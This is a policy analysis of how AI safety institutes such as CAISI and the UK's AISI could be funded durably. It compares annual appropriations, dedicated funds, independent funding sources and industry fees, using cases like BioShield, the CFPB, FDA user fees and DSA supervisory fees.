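Mandatory funding looks safer still because it continues if Congress does nothing, as with Social Security pensions. But Congress can often change it through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes out of 100. This removes one of the veto points that Moe relied on.

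A British funding settlement is a plan made by ministers. Parliament still votes the money each year, but a government with a majority rarely loses such a vote. An announced project may not even have a settlement behind it. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its Conservative predecessor had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying that its predecessor had never set the money aside.

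### Project BioShield's ten-year fund

The best-known American attempt to guarantee money for a neglected danger came after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The government wanted vaccines and treatments for anthrax, smallpox and similar threats, but it would be almost the only customer. A company could spend eight years developing a drug and then find that Congress had lost interest in buying it.

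To see why this puts companies off, suppose a drug costs $300 million to develop over eight years, and each year there is a 90% chance that Congress keeps the purchasing budget. The chance that the budget lasts all eight years is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The company would need a contract worth about $700 million to break even on average. If the money were certain, $300 million would be enough, so a guarantee can save the government money as well as attract companies.

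Congress used an advance appropriation to set aside $5.6 billion for ten years in a special reserve fund. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 then let the government agree to buy products that might be up to eight years from approval. The fund guaranteed money for purchases but did not pay for an agency's staff.

The first large contract went to VaxGen, a small company that agreed in 2004 to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million. The government cancelled the contract two years later because VaxGen had missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial. The government lost little, since it had agreed to pay on delivery, but the failure showed that small companies also needed money during development. In 2006 Congress created a new agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), to help pay for that stage.

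The fund later bought treatments for anthrax, botulism and smallpox. But from 2009 Congress moved money out of the fund through its yearly spending bills, and by 2013 it had taken about $2.3 billion, or two-fifths of the total. Most of this went to BARDA, and smaller amounts to basic research and pandemic flu. These were sensible uses, and the government could not buy drugs that nobody had developed. Still, a company that had planned for a $5.6 billion market was left with one of about $3.3 billion.

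The fund expired in September 2013. Congress authorized $2.8 billion for the next five years but voted the money one year at a time, and the total came to about $2.2 billion. The first year's $255 million was less than half of the original fund's yearly average, but the yearly sum had reached $710 million by 2018 and later passed $800 million. Annual votes therefore did not keep funding low in the long run, but they made the budget harder to predict, which is a serious problem for a company with an eight-year project. Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020 also brought attention back, so the programme has not yet gone through a long period of low attention while relying on annual funding.

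A similar fund could help an AI safety body sign long contracts for secure computing or new tests. BioShield's history suggests signing them early, because legislators find it easier to take uncommitted money than to break a contract. The fund would do less for salaries, which an agency pays gradually and cannot commit years ahead.

### A bureau with its own source of money

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) polices banks, lenders and debt collectors on behalf of their customers. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis. It has returned $21 billion to consumers in 15 years, according to *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Its founders expected the financial industry to lobby against its budget, so they kept its funding out of the yearly spending bills.

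The bureau's director decides how much money it reasonably needs and asks the Federal Reserve for it. The Federal Reserve must then pay this amount out of its own earnings, up to a ceiling. The 2010 law set the ceiling from 2013 onwards as follows:

ceiling = 12% × the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009 × growth in wage costs since then

The expenses were about $4.98 billion, which put the ceiling at $598 million in 2013. By 2025, wage growth had raised the ceiling to about $823 million.

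Payday lenders, who make small loans at high interest, challenged this arrangement in court. They argued that it broke the constitutional rule that money may leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a law is an appropriation if it names a source of public money and the purposes for spending it, and that the 2010 law did both. Justice Samuel Alito dissented because he thought the ruling would let an agency escape Congress's control over spending.

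Congress could still change the formula, and in July 2025 it reduced the 12% to 6.5% as part of a large tax and spending law. This lowered the ceiling by 46%, to about $446 million. Republicans passed the law through reconciliation without any Democratic votes. Senate Republicans had first tried to reduce the figure to zero, but the Senate parliamentarian decided that this did not qualify for reconciliation.

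The worse threat came from the bureau's own director. The Supreme Court's 2020 ruling allowed Donald Trump to dismiss the previous director freely, and he did so in February 2025. He temporarily gave the job to Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director. Vought told the staff to stop nearly all their work, and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already had about $712 million.

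That November the administration went further and argued that the bureau had no lawful source of money left. The Federal Reserve had been paying out more in interest than it took in since 2022, so the administration claimed the Fed had no "earnings" to hand over. On this reading, the bureau would have run out of money in early 2026.

Courts prevented this. A federal judge in Washington rejected the argument about earnings in December 2025, and Vought requested money again in January. In a separate case that a group of state attorneys general brought in Oregon, another judge ruled on 25 September 2026 that Vought's refusal to request funds had been unlawful and unconstitutional. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office said the ruling obliges his successor, Mark Paoletta, to request what the bureau needs. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reported that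 two other judges had reached similar decisions. The administration had suspended the policy by then, but it had almost closed the bureau, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*.

The fight over staff is less settled. In June 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the administration's plan to dismiss nearly two-thirds of the workforce, according to Berry (2026) in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* described a narrower result, in which the court refused to approve the plan immediately and sent it to a lower judge for review. The following month Vought told a House committee that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" and asked for tighter limits on its funding and powers, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*.

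### Protection from the wrong people

The CFPB's founders protected its funding from Congress but left it to the director to request the money. This was reasonable as long as the director wanted the bureau to work. Once a president could replace the director at will, the arrangement let one official cut off the money without a vote.

In January 2018 Mick Mulvaney, an earlier acting director who disliked the bureau, requested no money from the Federal Reserve and spent $177 million of the bureau's reserves instead. Despite this warning, Democrats did not change the funding formula when they controlled both houses of Congress in 2021 and 2022.

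Whether independent funding helps an agency therefore depends on who its opponents are. OTA's opponents were in Congress, so a source of income like the CFPB's might have saved it. Presidents have tried to close the Chemical Safety Board, while Congress has voted to fund it. If the board's funding had instead depended on a request from its chair, a hostile president could have appointed a chair who asked for none.

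Yearly budgets also give a friendly Congress a regular chance to instruct an agency. For example, the House's spending bill for 2027 calls for the National Weather Service to keep its staffing levels (McKenzie, 2026, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*). Legislators who have removed an agency from the yearly bill need another way to give it instructions.

A law for an AI safety body could avoid the CFPB's main weakness by making the payments automatic, so that nobody has to ask for them. A hostile director could still leave the money unspent, so the law would also need to name some duties, such as testing particular kinds of model, and give somebody the right to sue if the body neglected them. The CFPB had a staff union and a group of state governments ready to go to court. A small testing centre might have neither, and most of the people its work protects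 would not know that it had stopped.

### When a president withholds the money

Vought's job as budget director also gave him influence over agencies that Congress funds every year. Impoundment is a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has approved. Richard Nixon impounded money on a large scale in the early 1970s, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the act, a president can propose to cancel money and withhold it for up to 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. If Congress does not agree, the president has to release the money.

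But money with a deadline can expire during those 45 days. GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* defines a "pocket rescission" as a proposal the president sends so late in the financial year that the money expires before the agency can use it. The agency can then lose the money even if Congress never votes on the proposal.

In August 2025 Trump used a pocket rescission to cancel foreign aid worth $4.9 billion (Executive Watch, 2026, *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*). Aid organisations sued, but the Supreme Court let the administration withhold the money. The Court said that the 1974 act probably did not allow the lawsuit, and that the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs seemed to outweigh the harm to the groups suing. It also said this was not a final decision, so whether the tactic is legal remains unsettled.

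Trump tried it again on 25 September 2026, five days before the end of the financial year, with $810 million for health, education and other programmes. The House was in recess until after the November elections, so it had no practical way to consider the proposal in time, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). Some Republicans objected, including Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee.

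Four days later, GAO, Congress's audit office, issued a legal opinion titled *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*. It concluded that a president may not withhold money past its expiry date, whatever the amount. The White House replied that the act does not expressly forbid this, and Vought accused GAO of being partisan. GAO could sue the administration, but Roll Call thought the opinion would otherwise have little practical effect.

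Because of this tactic, a later spending deadline gives an agency's money real protection. A president who proposes in September to cancel money with no deadline must release it once the 45 days are up, unless Congress has agreed to the cancellation. One-year money expires on 30 September, so the president can withhold it until then. An AI safety body on an ordinary annual budget should therefore ask for money that stays available for at least two years, even if the amount is no larger. This would cost Congress nothing and would help protect the body in a lull, when few legislators would interrupt a recess over a few million dollars.

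### What Congress has voted for CAISI

CAISI already has this protection, because Congress sets no deadline for spending the money for NIST's laboratories, which includes CAISI's share. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST carried about $81 million of unspent laboratory money from 2025 into 2026.

CAISI is not guaranteed a share of NIST's funding. For 2026 Congress gave NIST $55 million for work on AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Roll Call reported that "up to $10 million" of this was for the centre. This is a maximum, so NIST could give the centre much less. The figure is also not legally binding, because it comes from the explanatory statement that accompanies the spending bill, though agencies usually follow such statements.

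The 1993 Supreme Court case *Lincoln v. Vigil* shows how exposed a small programme inside a larger agency is when Congress does not fund it by name. The Indian Health Service had closed a regional programme for disabled Native American children and moved its staff to a national one. Congressional committees had discussed the programme, and the agency had described it to them every year, but no spending law had ever named it. The Court ruled unanimously that judges could not review the closure, because Congress had given the agency a single sum and let it choose how to spend it. NIST's leaders, or the commerce secretary above them, could shrink CAISI in the same way without impounding any funds.

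Congress can prevent this by writing a minimum into the spending law itself. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill would require another part of the Commerce Department to spend "not less than" $16.4 million on enforcing trade rules against China. A similar sentence for CAISI would protect it better than a larger sum in an explanatory statement, although Congress would have to repeat it every year.

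CAISI's funding has held steady at $10 million, but NIST's overall budget has been much less secure. The table compares the president's requests with what Congress voted or proposed. The 2026 requests come from NIST (2025), and the other figures come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

| NIST budget, $ million | 2026 request | 2026 voted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
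| Laboratories, including CAISI | 707 | 844 | 729 | 725 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 0 | 175 | 0 | 175 |
| Manufacturing USA | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Buildings | 88 | 128 | 88 | 88 |
| Total without earmarks | 832 | 1,184 | 854 | 1,025 |
| Earmarks | 0 | 663 | 0 | 275 |

NIST's budget rose from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026, almost entirely because of earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects, often in their own districts. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* notes that the 2025 spending bill contained no earmarks. Excluding them, NIST's budget grew by about 2%, and money for its laboratories fell slightly.

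For 2026, Congress gave NIST about 42% more than the president had requested, excluding earmarks. The House bill for 2027 would exceed his request by 20%, but all of the extra money is for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers. The laboratories would get $4 million less than he requested. This is much what supporters of the second view would predict, since the partnership has customers in every member's state. The Senate Appropriations Committee has since proposed $1.1 billion for NIST in its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

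CAISI has been an exception to the president's cuts. For 2027 he asked Congress to reduce most of NIST's research but to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts. The slides by Gates and Szakal also give the present budget as $11 million, slightly above the $10 million ceiling, but list the new total as $28 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST expects to publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

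The president has favoured CAISI over NIST, the agency that houses it. This protects the centre for now but ties its growth to one administration's priorities. NIST justified the requested increase partly by the need to spread American AI abroad and to secure the country's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A later president with other aims could just as easily drop the request.

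A host agency can also lose money for reasons unrelated to AI. McKenzie reported that the administration defended its cuts to NIST by accusing the agency of a "radical climate agenda". If Congress accepted deep cuts to the laboratories in a year when few members were thinking about AI, CAISI would have to compete for the remaining money with older and much larger programmes.

More money would not have solved all of CAISI's problems. In 2025 NIST committed only $38 million of the $51 million Congress voted for its AI work. These figures cover more than CAISI, and the budget tables don't explain the gap. But an agency that cannot hire fast enough, or whose leaders are unsure what they are allowed to do, will leave money unspent and give Congress a reason to provide less next time.

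Budgets can also carry conditions that affect independence. NIST told Congress that it would follow new guidance against using federal funds to pay for publishing research, unless a statute specifically requires publication or an agency approves it in advance. The guidance seems aimed mainly at academic journal fees, and CAISI can put a report on its own website for almost nothing, so the effect on the centre may be small. Even so, the guidance is another reason to write a duty to publish into law.

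The 2027 budget is still undecided, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and a temporary law funds the government until 11 December 2026. Such laws normally hold agencies to about the previous year's rate of spending and stop them from starting new programmes. The White House and CAISI's supporters in Congress both want CAISI to grow in the 2027 budget year, but more than two months into that year, it cannot yet count on the money.

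### What AISI's settlement guarantees

AISI started with a larger and longer promise. In 2023, Rishi Sunak's government gave AISI's predecessor, a taskforce on advanced AI, £100 million. When it turned the taskforce into an institute that November, it promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. The promise came from ministers, and a new government took office eight months later.

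Labour replaced the promise with its own plan. Its June 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million, part of £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The review set departments' day-to-day budgets for the three years from April 2026 to March 2029, and investment budgets for a year longer. The article does not break down the £240 million by year, but it would average £80 million a year over three years or £60 million over four. The institute's own figure of £66 million a year falls between the two.

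HM Treasury called the £120 million it announced in October 2026 "additional", which suggests that it comes on top of the £240 million and would bring the total to £360 million. But the Treasury did not say which years the money covers or mention the earlier settlement. If the money is all new and has to last until March 2029, it could add around £50 million a year. If it covers a longer period, or includes money the government had already planned to spend, the increase would be smaller. It would certainly be wrong to treat the £120 million as an annual addition to the institute's budget.

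On any of these readings, AISI has several times as much money as CAISI and can plan further ahead. A researcher considering leaving a company can expect AISI to have a budget in two years, which CAISI cannot promise. This probably helps AISI's recruitment more than a somewhat larger one-year budget would.

But the settlement protects AISI only as long as the government wants to keep to it. The money went to the science department, which no longer exists, and ministers can normally move money between programmes without a new law. The institute's guaranteed money also runs out in March 2029, when day-to-day budgets under the review end. Britain must hold a general election by that August, so the institute's supporters in government will be preparing to face voters at about the same time, and an incoming government could set the next settlement without breaking any promise.

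## What industry fees protect and what they cost

When AISI's current funding settlement runs out in 2029, it will again compete with hospitals and schools for public money. An industry fee would spare it much of that competition, because the companies it oversees would pay its costs. A government that had lost interest in AI safety would then save taxpayers little by cutting AISI's budget.

However, companies that pay for a regulator may expect something in return, or look for ways to pay less. Existing fees differ considerably in how easy they make either.

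### Drug companies pay for faster decisions

American drug companies and patients' groups complained for much of the 1980s that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was slow to approve new drugs. Reviews still took an average of 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, companies would pay fees, and in return the FDA would use the money to hire reviewers and commit to deadlines. It promised to decide nine in ten urgent applications within six months and nine in ten ordinary ones within twelve, a limit later shortened to ten. By 2001 the average review took 19 months.

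In 2025 the FDA charged drug companies $4.3 million for each application with clinical data and just over $400,000 a year for each approved product, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. The agency pools the money and aims to raise 80% of it from the yearly fees, which do not depend on whether it approves the next application. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that fees covered 77% of the $1.76 billion the agency spent on reviewing drugs that year. Fees make up $3.3 billion of the agency's total budget of $6.9 billion, according to AgencyIQ's *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs*.

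Congress did not want the fees to become an excuse for cutting public money. The FDA may use them only if its ordinary budget stays at or above the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation, and it spends at least its 1997 amount of public money on drug review. In 2025 the minimum for drug review was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million. Cutting that spending by a third would have saved about $133 million but stopped the agency from using some $1.4 billion in fees. The minimum for the whole budget is much looser. Congress provided $3.52 billion against a minimum of $1.59 billion, so it could have cut the FDA's public money by more than half and still met that requirement.

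A floor protects only the work it covers. FDA staff feared that a House budget proposal for 2026 would force them to cut other programmes to keep drug review above its minimum, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*. A floor could also endanger a body with determined enemies, because a legislature that cut public funding below the floor would take away the fees as well, without having to vote against them.

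The fees did not stop the Trump administration from eliminating 3,500 FDA posts in 2025, nearly a fifth of the workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). FDA staff told AgencyIQ that the cuts had removed many of the people who negotiate the fees. But the fees may have protected drug review from the cuts. Staff time spent on drug review rose by 3% that year, to the equivalent of 5,153 full-time employees, according to the agency's own figures. That total is an average for a year that was half over when the layoffs came, so it could hide a later fall.

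The fees also don't free the FDA from the yearly spending bills, because Congress has to specify the amount in each one. The agency's emergency reserve would have covered about eleven and a half weeks at the end of September 2025. During the government shutdown that followed, the agency could use the reserve to continue existing reviews, but it could not accept new applications that required a fee.

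Every five years, Congress must also renew the FDA's right to charge fees. The current law ends on 30 September 2027, and the agency can't collect fees after that unless Congress renews it, as BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association, notes. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry negotiate the performance goals that the fees will pay for. Legislators have often treated the resulting bill as one they must pass, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. At one session on the programme's finances in November 2025, ten FDA officials met seven industry representatives, including employees of Eli Lilly, Bayer and Vertex, according to the FDA's minutes (2025).

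Congress has renewed the drug fees six times, while the CFATS chemical-site inspections ended at their fifth deadline. Drug companies have a strong reason to want renewal because they cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and fewer reviewers would mean longer waits. This also gives them a say in how the agency works. A body that tested AI models only with developers' agreement would be in a weaker position, because developers could release their models whether or not it had enough staff. If its fee came up for renewal during a lull in attention, the companies paying it would benefit if it lapsed.

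### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The deadlines may have made some decisions worse. In a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared new drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They found that 14% of the drugs approved near the deadline later left the market over safety problems or received a new "black-box" warning, the strongest that an American label can carry, compared with 3% of the rest.

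The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, one of its senior drug officials, also said that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then corrected the data. He admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed several too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gave his revised figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Only 28% of the drugs were therefore approved near a deadline by his count, so he and the FDA were apparently classifying the dates differently.

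These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If drugs approved near the deadline had been as safe as the others, four or five of them would have been problem drugs instead of 13. The result therefore depends on eight or nine drugs, which is why a few missing warnings mattered so much. A gap this wide is still unlikely to be due to chance.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) later extended the work to 337 drugs. It adjusted for the disease, the year, the urgency of the drug, the number of earlier treatments and the company's experience. The odds of a new black-box warning were about 3.3 times as high for drugs approved near a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were about 6.9 times as high, though withdrawals are rare and the second figure is less certain. The paper also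 showed that the deadlines had changed the timing of the agency's decisions. Once the six-month limit existed, an urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, a rush that did not occur before 1992.

None of this proves that the deadlines caused the harm. Difficult drugs may both take longer to review and be riskier, and adjusting for disease and novelty removes only part of that difference. The second study shares its lead researcher and many of its drugs with the first. But it suggests that reviewers under pressure may have caused the harm by giving too little attention to labels and plans for managing risk. Missing the goals could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars for staff. Carpenter and colleagues accepted that the deadlines might still do more good than harm, because patients got useful drugs sooner.

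Companies did not buy approvals with this money, and an agency could charge the same fees without promising any dates. But an AI developer would probably want dates. If it paid for a four-week test before each release and the testers found something strange in the last week, the testers would have a financial reason to finish on time.

### A nuclear regulator that its industry pays for

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. Since the early 1990s Congress has required it to recover nearly all of its costs from the companies it regulates, with some exceptions. In recent years, fees have paid for roughly 85% of its budget of about $940 million. Companies owe more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, and they also pay by the hour for the NRC's work on their applications.

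The fees go to the Treasury, and Congress still votes the commission's budget every year. But abolishing the commission would save taxpayers only about $140 million, and nobody may run a reactor without a licence. The commission has survived decades in which American companies built very few reactors and most voters rarely thought about nuclear safety. It also has a statute and does necessary work, so the fees only partly explain its survival.

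Industry fees gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission little protection in 2025, when the White House wanted more reactors quickly. In May Donald Trump signed an order requiring the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its approach to low doses of radiation and rewrite its rules by November 2026. The next month he dismissed one of its Democratic members, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. Hundreds of staff left. A year later, *Trump v. Slaughter* made it much harder for a dismissed commissioner to win in court.

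The order also told the commission to enforce the new deadlines with fixed caps on the hourly fees it could recover, so a review that ran past the cap would bring in no more money. This resembles the drug bargain, except that the president imposed it on the regulator.

Wanting faster decisions does not by itself show capture. Members of both parties had criticised the commission's slowness, and in 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up licensing and reduce fees for developers of advanced reactors. A slow review can also do harm if it delays a safe plant that would replace a coal-fired one. But the commission's independent income did not let it decide how to balance speed and care, because the president could change its leaders and its instructions without touching its budget.

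### Banks that could choose their supervisor

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised American savings banks, known as thrifts, from 1989 to 2011. It received no annual funding from Congress and relied mainly on fees from thrifts. A thrift that disliked its supervision could switch to another kind of bank charter and pay a different regulator instead. Banks could also switch to a thrift charter and come under the OTS, as Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, did in March 2007.

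Washington Mutual mattered far more to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) than any other thrift, supplying 12% to 15% of its income in the years before the financial crisis. A Senate investigation later found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but that the OTS had seldom forced it to correct them. The OTS's director, John Reich, once described the bank's chief executive as his largest "constituent". Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, which remains the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the OTS two years later.

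Fees alone do not explain the OTS's failure. The main supervisor of national banks also relied on fees from the banks it oversaw, and it survived the crisis. Regulators that did not depend on such fees also missed serious risks. The thrifts that the OTS supervised specialised in mortgages, where the losses were worst. But the OTS was unusual in depending on a few large fee-payers that could leave. Its leaders would have known that strict supervision could reduce its income, even if no bank ever said so.

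AI developers could face a similar choice if CAISI, AISI and private testing firms offered comparable tests and each kept the fees it charged. The most lenient tester might then collect the most money.

### Europe's bill for the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. Their owners must pay the European Commission a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. The owners cannot choose another supervisor for these duties, and the fee has no renewal date.

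The European Commission divides its estimated costs for the coming year among the services and adjusts each share for the number of users and the number of days the service was covered. In simplified form:

fee for one service = *C* × (*U* × *T*) ÷ (the sum of *U* × *T* over all services)

Here *C* is the estimated cost, *U* reflects the service's monthly users, and *T* is the fraction of the year it was covered. A provider's fee cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous year (Euronews, 2025). Suppose the Commission expects to spend €60 million and a service has a tenth of all users, making its share €6 million. If its provider made a profit of €4 billion, the cap would reduce the fee to €2 million.

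A company that made no profit pays nothing, however many users it has. Snap confirmed in 2023 that its fee would be zero, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, objected that loss-making rivals could create a lot of work for the regulator without contributing, according to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*. This weakness would matter for AI because a developer can have hundreds of millions of users and still lose money. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in the scheme in August 2026, after reporting 159 million monthly users in the EU (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists the fee among the duties of such services, but the cap would reduce OpenAI's fee to zero after any year in which it made a loss. Even when a company does pay, the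 money funds work under the Digital Services Act, so it would not pay for the AI Office's tests of dangerous capabilities.

Companies have fought the fee from the start. In September 2025 the EU's General Court cancelled the first year's bills for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission had counted users with data from two outside firms and described its method in an annex to each bill. The judges accepted that it could use one method for every company, but ruled that it had to set out that method in a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament and member states can block.

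The companies still did not get their money back at once. The judges had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, so they kept the bills in force for up to twelve months after the ruling became final. They reasoned in the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) that immediate refunds could leave the Commission without the means to do its work. Meta expected its 2024 fee to be €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That is about a fifth of the €58.2 million the Commission charged that year.

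By March 2026 eleven cases were pending, including appeals in the first two. Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat had filed new cases, and their complaints included how the Commission calculates a group's profits, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). Yet every company had paid its latest bill by the deadline, for a total of €54.8 million, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission hired staff later than planned in 2025 and used only €42.6 million of the €58.2 million it had collected for that year. The remaining €15.7 million will count towards its costs for 2027.

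### Oil royalties and donated computing

Public bodies also handle industry money that does not pay for oversight, and some of the best-known scandals about industry influence involve such money. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and regulated rig safety. The leases and royalties brought in billions of dollars a year, mostly for the Treasury. More drilling increased that revenue, and stricter safety rules could delay drilling.

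In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that staff in one of the Minerals Management Service's royalty offices had accepted gifts from oil companies and had taken drugs and had sex with some of the companies' employees. Two years later an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The service had only about 60 inspectors for several thousand offshore facilities in the Gulf. A presidential commission concluded that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate the service's work at the expense of safety.

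The government broke up the service and gave leasing, revenue collection and safety to three separate offices. The commission also recommended that oil companies pay more of the cost of regulating them, and Congress raised their inspection fees. So a scandal that people sometimes cite against industry funding led to more of it. The service's trouble was that it had to maximise income from an activity and also restrain it. An AI safety body could face the same conflict if its department also had to sell the country's AI systems abroad, even if companies paid the body nothing.

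Voluntary contributions carry a different risk. Britain's October 2026 plan for AI includes £100 million of public money for a laboratory on AI and biological threats. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to relevant models, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Neither company is giving cash. The plan's £120 million for AISI is public money.

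On paper, the two companies could supply two-thirds of the laboratory's resources. Their actual spending would probably be lower, because the figures include credits for their own products. The laboratory may gain a great deal from models it could not otherwise use. But it can spend credits only with the company that issued them, and once its researchers have built their methods around a particular model, losing access to it would set back their work.

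The conflict of interest is milder than it would be if AISI accepted the same gift, because the laboratory's main job is to defend against disease, not to judge its donors' products. But a biosecurity laboratory might well ask which AI models give the most help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and two of the obvious models to test would belong to its donors. If the donors had paid the same sums as a compulsory fee, they could not reduce the payment in response to results they disliked.

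### Raising $100 million from AI developers

Suppose Congress wanted to raise $100 million a year for a testing body, about the sum that Jay Obernolte said CAISI needed, and charged developers in proportion to their revenue. The writer Benjamin Todd estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July. This projects recent sales over a whole year, so actual yearly revenue may be quite different, but the estimate is close enough to show the scale. At that level of revenue, a 0.1% fee on these two companies alone would raise the $100 million.

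Google and Meta also train frontier models, but they earn most of their money from advertising, and it is hard to say how much of that revenue depends on AI. The simplest solution is to charge Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic on their total revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion in 2025 and Meta about $200 billion. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue brings the base to $700 billion and lowers the rate to about 0.014%.

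| What the fee is based on | Rate | Largest payer's bill | Left if the largest payer pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, equal revenue | 0.1% | $50 million | $50 million |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, revenue split 60:40 | 0.1% | $60 million | $40 million |
| Total revenue of all four companies | 0.014% | $57 million (Alphabet) | $43 million |
| All four, none paying more than 40% of the total | 0.01% for Alphabet, 0.02% for the others | $40 million each (Alphabet and Meta) | $60 million |

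Adding Google and Meta lowers the fee for OpenAI and Anthropic to about $7 million each if their revenues are equal, but the body still gets more than half of its income from one company. By comparison, Washington Mutual never supplied more than about 15% of the OTS's income. Limiting any one company's share helps somewhat, but with four payers the limit can't go below 25%, and at that level they all pay the same amount regardless of revenue.

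This concentration matters more if the largest payer can avoid the fee. These rates would not make a company give up the American market, but a developer might avoid the fee by training its models just below the law's threshold or by moving revenue into a part of the company that the law does not cover. The law could keep the body's income at $100 million by charging the remaining payers more. If Alphabet avoided the fee, the others' rate would rise from 0.014% to 0.033%, and they could fairly make the complaint that Meta and ByteDance made in Europe.

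A company is more likely to dispute its fee than to leave. If Alphabet withheld $57 million while disputing in court what counts as revenue, a reserve as large as the FDA's would cover only about $22 million of it. The body would need around 30 weeks of spending in reserve to get through a year. Europe's arrangement is cheaper because companies there pay first and argue afterwards. But if Alphabet paid for four years and then won back everything, the body would owe $228 million, more than twice the body's annual budget. Most disputes are about the size of a bill, so the law could limit refunds to the amount overcharged.

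### Which safeguards answer which dangers

Changes to the fee's design can partly fix most of the problems in these cases. No single change fixes all of them, and some have drawbacks.

| Danger | Safeguard | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators use fees to replace public money | A minimum level of public funding | If breaking the minimum also stops the fees, opponents can use it to close the body |
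| Payers bargain with the body over renewal | A permanent right to charge fees, with goals set by the legislature | The body loses a regular chance to ask for more |
| Companies move to a lenient supervisor | One fee for every large developer selling in the country, whoever tests its models | Companies can still stay just below the threshold |
| Companies withhold disputed payments | Payment first, limited refunds and a reserve | A large refund could still disrupt the budget |
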